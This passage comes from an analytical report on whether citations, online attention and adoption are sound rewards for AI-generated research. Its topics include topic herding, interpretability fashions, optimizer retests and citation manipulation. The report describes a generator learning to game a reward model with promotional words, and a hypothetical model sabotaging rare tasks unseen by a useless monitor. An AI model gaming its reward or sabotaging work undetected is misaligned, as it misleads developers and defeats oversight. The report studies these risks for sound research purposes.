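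*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics papers and found no consistent difference in citations between AI-assisted papers and others over equal periods after publication. This doesn't contradict the reversal, because the study compared AI-assisted papers with other papers and did not test whether complexity predicts quality within each group. It also covered papers in a biomedical index, while Kusumegi and colleagues examined which preprints got published at all.

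### Why a free cue stops being informative

Good prose used to take effort, and authors with good results had more reason to make it. Suppose 100 authors have strong results, 100 have weak ones, and polishing a paper takes 20 hours. Authors with strong results expect acceptance, so 80 of them polish their papers, while 20 of the others do. 80% of polished papers are then strong. If a language model can polish papers without effort from the authors, all 200 use it, and 50% of polished papers are strong, the same share as among all papers.

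This explains why the cue would disappear but not why it would reverse. Complexity may now indicate how much of the text a model wrote. Authors who use AI only to correct grammar keep most of their own style, while those who let it write everything may also take less care with their research.

Online job markets have seen a similar change. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Afterwards, the correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer responded fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulates a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Kusumegi and colleagues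 warn that reviewers may likewise rely more on authors' reputations, which would strengthen the effects of fame.

A generator in training would probably learn to exploit wording before it learned to produce better ideas. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for the word "groundbreaking" and 1 point for a much better idea. The generator uses the word in half of its outputs but produces a much better idea only once in a thousand. If it writes eight ideas for each research goal, over 99% of these groups will contain some ideas with the word and some without it, but fewer than 1% will contain a much better idea.

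The group comparison described earlier makes this worse, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight otherwise equal ideas use the word, they get +1 and the other four get −1, however small the bonus is. So almost every group pushes the generator strongly towards the word.

A reward model trained on full papers from before 2023 could also learn to associate complex prose with quality, then apply this to AI-written text, where complex prose may indicate lower quality. Kale and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training on extracted ideas, which leave out much of the papers' original wording.

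A developer could also have a second model rewrite every new idea in the same plain style before scoring it. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays they edited, so the developer would have to check that each rewrite kept the original idea. Rewriting also wouldn't remove false content, such as invented performance claims.

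The same study found that AI-written reviews for ICLR 2026 focused less on clarity and more on reproducibility and scalability than human reviews did. If such reviews influence decisions, a model trained on acceptance might learn to claim scalability in its papers instead of writing them clearly.

### Clear writing as part of quality

Some effects of writing belong in the reward. Feld and colleagues argue that writing is an important part of a paper's quality, and they cite an experiment by Freeling and colleagues (2021) in which undergraduates understood abstracts better after the writing had been improved. Berkes and Gaetani's results suggest that familiar language helps researchers in other fields apply an idea. Spelling out abbreviations can also help readers. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* reports that "UA" has 18 meanings in medicine.

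These benefits count as usefulness to later work. Clear writing doesn't make a result correct or important, so a score for correctness or importance should not rise when an editor improves the prose. The economists in the editing experiment rated overall quality, which can reasonably include writing, so some of the increase was deserved. There is much less reason to reward promotional words or short titles, because none of these studies shows that they help readers understand or use the research.

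Berkes and Gaetani point out that accessible language may lose precision that specialists need. In alignment research, for example, "the model is honest" is easier to read than "the model gave accurate answers to 90% of the questions it did not refuse", but it omits the refusals.

A developer who wants to reward clarity could measure it separately by asking readers to explain a proposal's method and main limitation, since adding promotional words like "groundbreaking" to the proposal would not improve their answers.

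## Topic fashion and herding: evidence from large paper collections

A paper's topic affects how many people are writing papers that could cite it. A paper on a growing topic can therefore collect more citations than an equally good paper on a quiet one, even if every reader judges both fairly.

### How growth raises citation counts

Suppose every paper in a field cites 30 others, picked at random from those the field published in the previous five years. If the field publishes a steady 100 papers a year, each year's papers make 3,000 citations to 500 earlier papers. Each earlier paper gets 6 citations a year on average, or 30 over five years.

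A field that doubles its output every year might have published 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 papers in the past five years and 3,200 this year. This year's papers contain 96,000 citations to only 3,100 earlier papers, so each earlier paper gets about 31 citations a year, or 155 over five years. That is five times as many as in the static field, although quality plays no part in either example.

| Yearly growth of the field | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
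|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in five years, with 30 references per paper | 30 | 40 | 86 | 155 |
| The same, with 15 references per paper | 15 | 20 | 43 | 77 |

Real authors also cite papers outside their field, which passes some of the extra citations on to older fields.

A paper's citation count also depends on how much its field grows after publication. If the doubling field stopped growing just after a paper came out and stayed at 3,200 papers a year, the paper would get about 47 citations instead of 155. A reward model trained on papers from the boom would still predict 155.

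Normalized citations correct for a topic's growth only if the field categories match the topics. If the doubling topic is a small part of a category whose average paper gets 30 citations, a typical paper on that topic scores about 5 times the average. Comparing only ideas for the same research goal helps more, but if the goal is broad, such as "detect deception in language models", a model can still choose the most fashionable method.

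### The growth of AI safety research

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026. The share about AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Some of the rise may come from authors who now describe similar work as safety research, since the model classified papers by title and abstract alone.

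The share grew by about 60% a year, and the conferences grew too. In the simple model above, 60% growth gives a paper about 100 citations in five years instead of 30. The real advantage is probably smaller, because safety papers also cite many general machine learning papers. Still, a developer who normalized safety papers' citations against those of AI papers as a whole would give safety papers credit for their topic's growth.

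Data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) cover more of the literature. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype* reports ETO's estimate that safety made up 2% of AI research. For 2019 to 2024, ETO's *AI safety* page lists average citations per safety article of 90 for Carnegie Mellon, 74 for MIT, 71 for Stanford, 57 for Tsinghua and 51 for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These averages are high, but they don't show that safety papers get more citations than other AI papers. That comparison would require the same institutions' averages for all their AI research, matched by year. A few famous papers could also account for much of each average.

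### Large fields and established papers

Once a field is large, its citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Electrical engineering shows the pattern:

| Papers published per year | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
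| Share of citations to the top 0.1% of papers | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| Share to the top 1% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| Share to the bottom half | 43.7% | just over 20% | just over 20% |

The most cited papers also keep their rank for longer in larger fields. Across all subjects, the rank correlation between one year's list of the 50 most cited papers and the next year's rises from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most cited papers get as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% get about 17% fewer.

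Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to read understand new work by relating it to famous work, so authors present their ideas as extensions of well-known papers. And when many new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention, so none has time to spread through the whole field.

Fields get older as they get larger, so other explanations are possible. But field size still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for time. Experienced researchers also cited famous papers more as their fields grew, so the change didn't come only from newcomers who had read less.

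According to a regression on papers from 1980, a successful paper takes a median of nine years to join the 0.1% most cited in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. This would make early citation counts a better guide to which papers will reach the top in a field as large as machine learning. But a paper that rises within months depends more on early attention, and less on people having tried the idea and found that it works.

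Large fields also have a smaller share of papers that replace earlier work. Chu and Evans call a paper disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the papers it built on. The share of disruptive papers falls from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000. Part of this drop may be an artefact of longer reference lists, which make later papers more likely to cite both a paper and the work it built on.

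If these patterns hold in machine learning, a model that maximizes predicted citations would do well to propose extensions of famous papers.

### Scientists who use AI

Researchers can gain citations while their field covers a narrower range of topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) found this pattern in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. A classifier identified 310,957 papers that used AI, from older machine learning methods to language models.

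Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.8 times as many citations. The typical AI paper collected about twice as many citations a year as other papers. The advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish its cause.

The study converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers, with similar papers getting similar lists, and measured the range of topics by how widely batches of papers spread out. AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range than other papers, and the range was narrower in all six sciences and in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. Citations were also spread less evenly among AI papers. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has them all, was 0.754, compared with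 0.690 for other papers.

A 4.6% difference is small, and some of it may reflect shared AI methods rather than narrower questions. Papers that use the same methods share vocabulary and references, which could make them look alike even if one is about proteins and the other about earthquakes.

The study also gives little support to the idea that scientists chase citations. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding were almost unrelated to how much scientists used AI on it, while data availability mattered much more. Scientists seem to have used AI where it worked, and citations followed. A model rewarded for citations would move towards the same data-rich topics, regardless of how the citation advantage arose.

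Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. This suggests that many groups worked in parallel on a popular result without building on each other's work.

### Why crowding can be rational

Researchers may have good reasons to crowd into one approach even when the field would do better if they spread out. Suppose ten teams are trying to solve a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of being workable, and approach B has a 30% chance. If an approach is workable, each team that tries it has a 40% chance of solving the problem.

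If all ten teams choose A, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 60%. If six choose A and four choose B, the chance rises to 68%. But suppose each team's paper gets one citation from every other team that uses the same approach. When all ten teams use A, a team that switches to B alone drops from nine citations to none, so nobody switches.

Credit for solving the problem has the opposite effect. Suppose the first team to solve it gets all the credit, and every successful team is equally likely to be first. If every team works on A, each has a 6.0% chance of getting the credit. A team working alone on B has a 12% chance of solving the problem but only a 6.6% chance of getting the credit, because a team on A will often solve it first. A team gains by switching only if the solution brings more than about 1,400 extra citations. Whether teams herd therefore depends on how much of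 their reward comes from solving the problem and how much from working on a busy topic.

Human researchers have different tastes, so a few will probably choose B anyway. If all ten teams relied on one model trained on citations, they would be more likely to make the same choice.

### When popular topics deserve their popularity

A topic may be popular because experts have good evidence that it will work, and concentrating on it can speed up progress. If A in the example instead had a 90% chance of being workable, but each team on a workable approach had only a 5% chance of success, moving one of the ten teams to B would lower the chance of a solution from 36% to 34%. Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work may help researchers replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner.

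New topics also don't attract more citations in every field. Thelwall and Sud (2020), in *Do new research issues attract more citations?*, compared 25 subject categories. In organic chemistry, articles on new issues usually had more citations than other articles, but in history they usually had fewer. Some new issues were temporary, such as disease outbreaks or the subject of a journal's special issue.

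Popularity is probably evidence that a topic is promising, since researchers may spend years on the topics they choose. But a reward for new research should depend on what one more paper would add. In the original example, the tenth team on A would still get more citations than a first team on B, even though it raises the chance of a solution by only about 0.2 percentage points and the team on B would raise it by about 5.

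### Sparse autoencoders

The study of individual neurons in AI models is a recent example of a popular topic whose value experts later questioned. Neurons are simple units, and a language model contains millions of them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside AI models, had hoped to work out what each neuron does, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

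The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. To separate these concepts, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites the neurons' activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

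Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a reasonable bet in 2023, because the median neuron in Anthropic's study of a small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Researchers then developed many kinds of SAE and applied them to leading models. A citation reward in 2024 would probably have favoured another SAE variant over a proposal to return to studying neurons, because a new SAE paper had far more later papers to cite it.

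*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, was almost perfect. Detectors that used one or a few SAE features did worse on the new disguises.

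The team stopped giving priority to fundamental SAE research and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in it. They still found SAEs useful for exploring data. From one feature, they learned that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. Fixing this flaw in the data helped the linear probes too, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

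Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not have won this test. He thought the result was better evidence about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that good early results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

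Citation counts would have been slow to reflect this change of opinion. A paper that criticises SAEs has to cite the papers that introduced them, so the negative results added to their citation counts. A reward model trained on citations up to 2025 would probably have kept favouring new SAE variants. By December 2025, the DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on more practical problems, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

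### The return to neurons

In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder (SAE) features do. A month later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues) reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known.

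Neurons became a fashionable topic in October 2026, after *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went viral. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. A neuron has two "poles" because its positive and negative activity can have different meanings. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these poles had one main job. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

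Two studies in November tested parts of this idea. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, found in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. Using random text as the alternative made this test easier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

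Other researchers dispute how far these results go:

- **Model size:** inneratom-ai, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in error within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons, and about twenty times as many as the smallest.
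- **Superposition:** Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the channel that carries information between a model's layers, but not in the neurons that the recent studies examined.
- **Strength of the argument:** According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nanda disputes the essay too.

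In autumn 2026, citation counts and online attention would have rewarded different topics. Citation counts still favoured SAEs because the neuron papers were only weeks or months old. Online attention had switched to neurons within days of Cammarata's essay, although Arora and colleagues had reported a related result nine months earlier. Each signal favoured one side before researchers had settled the question.

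Neither signal measures whether reading neurons makes AI safer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a result similar to the one that disappointed SAE researchers. But neurons need no extra training, and they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

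Anthropic's main interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from its long-term effort to break models down into components, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). It has turned to work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. Both SAEs and neurons could therefore matter less for safety than their popularity suggests. Comparing them with simple classifiers on safety tasks would test their value more directly than counting the papers about them.

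## Code reuse and method uptake in machine learning

The number of people who use a method might help show whether it works, because users learn something about how well it performs. The number of papers about the method doesn't show this. Use also leaves public records within days or weeks, long before most citations arrive.

### Records of use

On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, users can star a project or copy it to their own account, which is called forking. A star takes one click and may be only a bookmark, so it doesn't show that anyone ran the code. Forks add little information because projects with many stars usually have many forks. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, a 2023 study of machine learning, robotics and control papers, uses stars alone for this reason.

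Software dependencies are stronger evidence, because a program's dependency list names the packages it needs to run. But they leave out people who rewrite a method themselves, and they can include thousands of users of a popular package who never chose the methods inside it.

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing trained models and datasets, counts downloads and likes. *Learning From the Best* (2026) points out that downloads include automated retrievals, so a test server that fetches a model every night adds more downloads than a person who fetches it once and uses it for a year. Likes come from people, but *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) notes that someone may like a model for its documentation, speed or novelty rather than its accuracy.

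Inclusion in a standard library is a much slower signal. The rule of thumb in the *Frequently Asked Questions* of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, is that an algorithm needs at least three years since publication, more than 200 citations and wide use. Inclusion therefore partly repeats the citation count. Gaël Varoquaux, one of the library's maintainers, wrote in 2023 that the bar had become even higher because the team was putting work such as documentation ahead of new algorithms. A good method can therefore be left out solely because of the team's priorities.

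Researchers also run other people's methods in their own experiments. The results can show how well a method works for someone who didn't invent it, but researchers often run an older method only to show that their own beats it, so they have little reason to get the best performance out of it.

The table compares some of these records with citations and with each other. The last column uses the earlier conversion and is approximate because many items have tied counts.

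| Measures compared | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|
| Stars and citations, software engineering papers | 0.17 | 55% |
| Stars and citations a year later, AI papers, 2019 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Stars and one-year citations, AI papers, 2024–25 | 0.37 | 62% |
| Stars and citations, AI papers with their own code, by year | over 0.7 | over 75% |
| Downloads and likes, Hugging Face models | 0.36 | 62% |
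| Downloads and use in apps, Hugging Face models | 0.29 | 59% |
| Likes and use in apps, Hugging Face models | 0.66 | 73% |

The lowest figure for stars comes from *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) and the highest from *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?* (2020). The two in between come from *GitScholar* (Guandalino, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which linked 444,000 GitHub projects to 558,000 AI papers. For each paper, *GitScholar* added up the stars of every project whose description mentions it, so a paper named in a famous library's description gets credit for all of that library's stars. The 2020 study counted only the stars of the paper's own code, which may be why its correlation is much higher.

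Guandalino and colleagues see the rise from 0.26 to 0.37 as a sign that stars have become more reliable, but the two samples differ too much to be sure. Stars in the later sample were counted on a single day in June 2025, when some papers had been out for a year and others for only a few hours.

Stars are most useful early in a paper's life. The researchers trained models to find the 1,000 papers, out of 94,525, that would have the most citations after a year. At best, adding GitHub data raised the share the models found by 12 percentage points, even though they already had the authors' records and the citations so far. Almost all of the most cited 1% of AI papers appeared on GitHub within a year, compared with 77% of all AI papers. But the study measured success by citations, so it can't show whether stars identify good papers or only ones that will become popular. Guandalino and colleagues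 also warn that people can fake engagement on GitHub.

For Hugging Face models, likes match use in apps much better than downloads do, according to *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024). This is surprising, since a download seems closer to use than a like does. Automated downloads may explain part of the difference. Hugging Face also reports likes over a model's whole life but downloads only for the past month.

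High usage counts can attract more users, much as high citation counts attract more citations. Borges and Valente (2018) surveyed 791 developers for *What's in a GitHub Star?*, and three out of four said they consider a project's stars before using or contributing to it.

### Use as a partial test

A machine learning method that doesn't work is likely to lose users, because it can waste weeks of their work and a lot of computing time. Continued use is therefore better evidence that a method works than a citation or a GitHub star.

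Uptake is only a partial test of a method, because users see how their own project turned out but not how it would have turned out with another method. This makes small improvements very hard to notice. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that in language modelling, a 2% change in a model's prediction error can correspond to a 40% change in the computing power needed to reach it. By the same formula, a method that saves 10% of the computing power lowers the error by only about half a per cent. A team that trains one model with the new method cannot see that difference.

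Retests can, because researchers run the popular method and its rivals under the same conditions.

### Changes to the Transformer

The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models, and researchers have proposed hundreds of changes to it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 of these changes in a shared codebase and found that most did not improve performance. Practitioners had already ignored most of the changes, since the widely used models of the time stayed close to the original design. In this case, adoption was a better indicator than publication of which changes worked.

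In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on the same text with the same settings, then compared average accuracy on twelve benchmarks. Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt and seven made no clear difference. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. With one of those two, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

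Their conclusion may be too negative. At the larger size, seven changes or combinations that had looked promising finished training, and all seven beat the standard design, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The comparison uses a single run of the standard design, so an unlucky run would make all seven look better than they are, but runs at the smaller size typically varied by only 0.2 points. One of the seven was QK-Norm, which Alibaba's Qwen3 models use. It had missed the strict threshold at 1.2 billion parameters but gained 1.4 points at 3 billion. Here, users may have recognised a useful change that a cautious retest would have rejected.

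A retest can also be unfair to a method. Zhao and colleagues used the same settings throughout because tuning each change separately could give some an advantage, but this penalises changes that need different settings. Their version of HyperConnections also left out a part that their code didn't support, so its poor result is weak evidence about the original method.

### Claimed and measured speedups

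Comparisons between optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, depend heavily on how each one is tuned. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models for years, and researchers have been retesting its rivals since at least 2020, when Schmidt and colleagues published *Descending through a Crowded Valley*. They found that the best optimizer depended on the problem and that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups.

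Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, asked whether this was still true for language models. They list ten newer optimizers with their claimed speedups over AdamW, nine of which were at least twofold.

They then tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The training text ranged from the usual 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter to eight times as much. To tune an optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the error, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this in full for six combinations of model size and amount of data. For larger models, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted. At 1.2 billion parameters, they used fitted formulas to predict those values. As a check, they ran the full search for AdamW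 at that size, and the predicted settings did almost as well as those the search found.

Speedup here is the ratio of the training data two optimizers need to reach the same error. If a new optimizer needs 10 billion tokens and AdamW needs 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup with equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | 1.3 to 1.4 on the smallest models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
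| Soap | 1.4 | about the same as Muon |
| Mars and Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |

Weak baselines explain much of the gap. Many earlier papers had compared their optimizer with a version of AdamW that used settings from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Wen and colleagues made AdamW twice as fast on a small model by changing one of those settings, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. An optimizer no faster than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have looked twice as fast. The Soap paper was one of the few with a separately tuned baseline, and its claim was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

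At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedup did not make the models better at tasks. With the most training data, average benchmark accuracy was 67.2% for AdamW and 67.0% for Muon.

Citations would have been a poor guide here, because every later optimizer paper cites the earlier ones it claims to beat. Adoption was a better guide, since most developers of large models had ignored all these optimizers when the study appeared. The notable exception was Moonshot, which trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon. But developers could have ignored the optimizers out of habit, without knowing the claims were exaggerated.

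### Muon since 2025

Muon then spread to large models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with it. If adoption is a good test of quality, Muon should have a clear advantage, but later retests have given conflicting results on whether it does.

Qiu and colleagues found that Muon gave a speedup of about 1.4 times at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They argue that its advantage shrinks only when researchers adjust its settings incorrectly for larger models. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, still measured a speedup of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A version that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed gave a speedup of 20% to 30%. It also beat AdamW in an 8-billion-parameter run with hand-chosen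 settings.

The answer also depends on what the retest measures. In small-model tests in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison with equal data. With equal training time, Muon won on images but AdamW won on language, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time. A more efficient implementation could change that result, since Wen, Hall and colleagues cite evidence that good engineering can cut the overhead of such optimizers to under 10%.

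Developers also train a language model further on specific tasks before they release it. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, report that with enough initial training data, models that started with AdamW perform better after this second stage than models that started with Muon. But in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), models that started with Muon did better on all four benchmarks, even with eight times the usual data. Both results could hold if AdamW's advantage appears only with more data than that, or depends on how researchers tune the second stage.

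Muon's uptake is good evidence that it works reliably at scale. Kimi K2, for example, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in error. Uptake is much weaker evidence of how much Muon improves on AdamW, though large developers may have run comparisons they haven't published.

Where a fair retest is possible, a developer can use its result as the reward instead of adoption. For example, an AI system that designs optimizers could be rewarded for their measured speedup over a well-tuned AdamW. Adoption would be most valuable as a reward where nobody can run such a test, but that is also where it is hardest to check whether adoption reflects quality.

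### Other reasons for uptake

People often use whatever their software offers first. Most training frameworks use AdamW by default, and Muon takes extra work because some parts of a model still need AdamW. AdamW is also less sensitive to the choice of settings. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* reports that picking one of the tested settings at random would lose an expected 13.7% of performance compared with the best setting for Muon, and 7.5% for AdamW. A team that can make only one attempt could sensibly choose AdamW even if Muon is better when well tuned. Ease of use, like clear writing, makes research more useful but not more correct or important.

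Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Specialised chips worsen the problem because they make other ideas harder to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI, where chips designed for Transformers could hold back alternatives such as models that produce text by diffusion, the method behind many image generators.

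Two teams may have ranked the optimizer Muon differently because they used different hardware. Semenov and colleagues (2025) ranked two other optimizers above Muon, while Wen, Hall and colleagues ranked Muon higher. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that Semenov's team processed less text per step, which suits the few graphics chips it seems to have used. Wen's team had 128 of Google's AI chips, which need more text per step to run efficiently.

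A large company can also demonstrate a method at a scale its inventors couldn't afford. Few university groups can train a model the size of Kimi K2, so an equally good optimizer without a company's backing would look riskier to the next developer.

A reward model could learn all of these patterns. It would then favour small changes to standard designs that run well on current chips, and underrate ideas that need new software or hardware.

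### Alignment methods

Some alignment research spreads quickly because it improves products. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's comparisons of a model's answers. Alignment researchers helped develop RLHF, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong post, argues that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that companies would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway. One commenter replied that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and earlier models, and later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and behaved so badly that the commenter considered it commercially unviable. That comparison is weak because it rests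 on another user's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

Even if the commenter is right, RLHF's spread shows that it made chatbots more useful, not that it would keep a much more capable system safe. The post's author defends the research but also says that RLHF fails in important ways.

Andrew Critch argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that companies almost instantly use any advance in making AI do what people want, because it helps them ship products faster. A reward for adoption would therefore favour this kind of alignment research, whatever its value for safety. Safety benchmarks may not correct this bias. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many of them correlate highly with models' general capabilities, so a method that only makes models more capable can also raise their safety scores.

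How much this matters depends on whether improving current products helps with later systems. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that making Anthropic's Claude friendly is a different problem from making it safe to build a system far more capable than people. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, make the same distinction but allow that some work on current models might help with the harder problem. They add that many researchers hope to use well-behaved models to align the next generation. If that works, adoption today is a better sign of long-term value than the first post suggests.

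A further problem with safety methods is that users may not notice when one fails. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI tasks a week and a model sabotages one in a million. On average, the first case would occur after about two years. Until then, a monitor that never detects sabotage would seem to work perfectly, while a better monitor that raises ten false alarms a week would annoy its users. Users would therefore adopt the useless monitor. The argument that users test a method assumes that they suffer quickly when it fails, but in this case they would suffer only from the false alarms.

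Other alignment research leaves hardly any record of use:

- **Negative results:** A paper that shows a popular safety test doesn't work succeeds when people stop using the test. The negative results on sparse autoencoders, for example, led a team to change its priorities, which no download count would record.
- **Theory:** A proof that some training method can't guarantee honesty gives people nothing to install. GitHub projects also mention mathematics papers much less often than AI papers.
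- **Safeguards for future systems:** A method for controlling models far more capable than today's has no users until such models exist.

Adoption does measure something important, because a safeguard protects people only if it is installed. The LessWrong post *AI safety needs startups* takes this view and urges researchers to build safety into products that customers rely on, instead of hoping that a large AI company will implement their findings. This is a good reason to reward adoption of safeguards that current systems need, provided that someone also tests whether they work.

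To credit negative results, a developer could ask safety teams which papers led them to change or abandon a method. This would take more effort than counting downloads, but it would capture decisions that don't appear in GitHub data.

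## Documented manipulation of citations, reviews and usage counts

People sometimes inflate their citations, reviews and usage counts without doing better research, usually to get jobs, rise in rankings or attract investors. The same methods would raise a reward based on these measures.

### Bought and planted citations

Google Scholar, a search engine for research, counts citations from almost any document it finds online. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) showed that posting false papers could raise citation counts. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed staff at leading universities and found that over 60% of those who consider citations when hiring or promoting get them mainly from Google Scholar.

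Ibrahim's team invented a scientist, had ChatGPT write 20 papers under that name that cited only each other, and posted them on preprint sites. Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations, the total if each paper cites the other 19. One site later deleted its copies, but the citations remained.

The researchers then bought 50 more citations from a company that advertised them. The citations appeared in five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry. Two of the five papers had reference lists but didn't mention any of the listed works in the main text.

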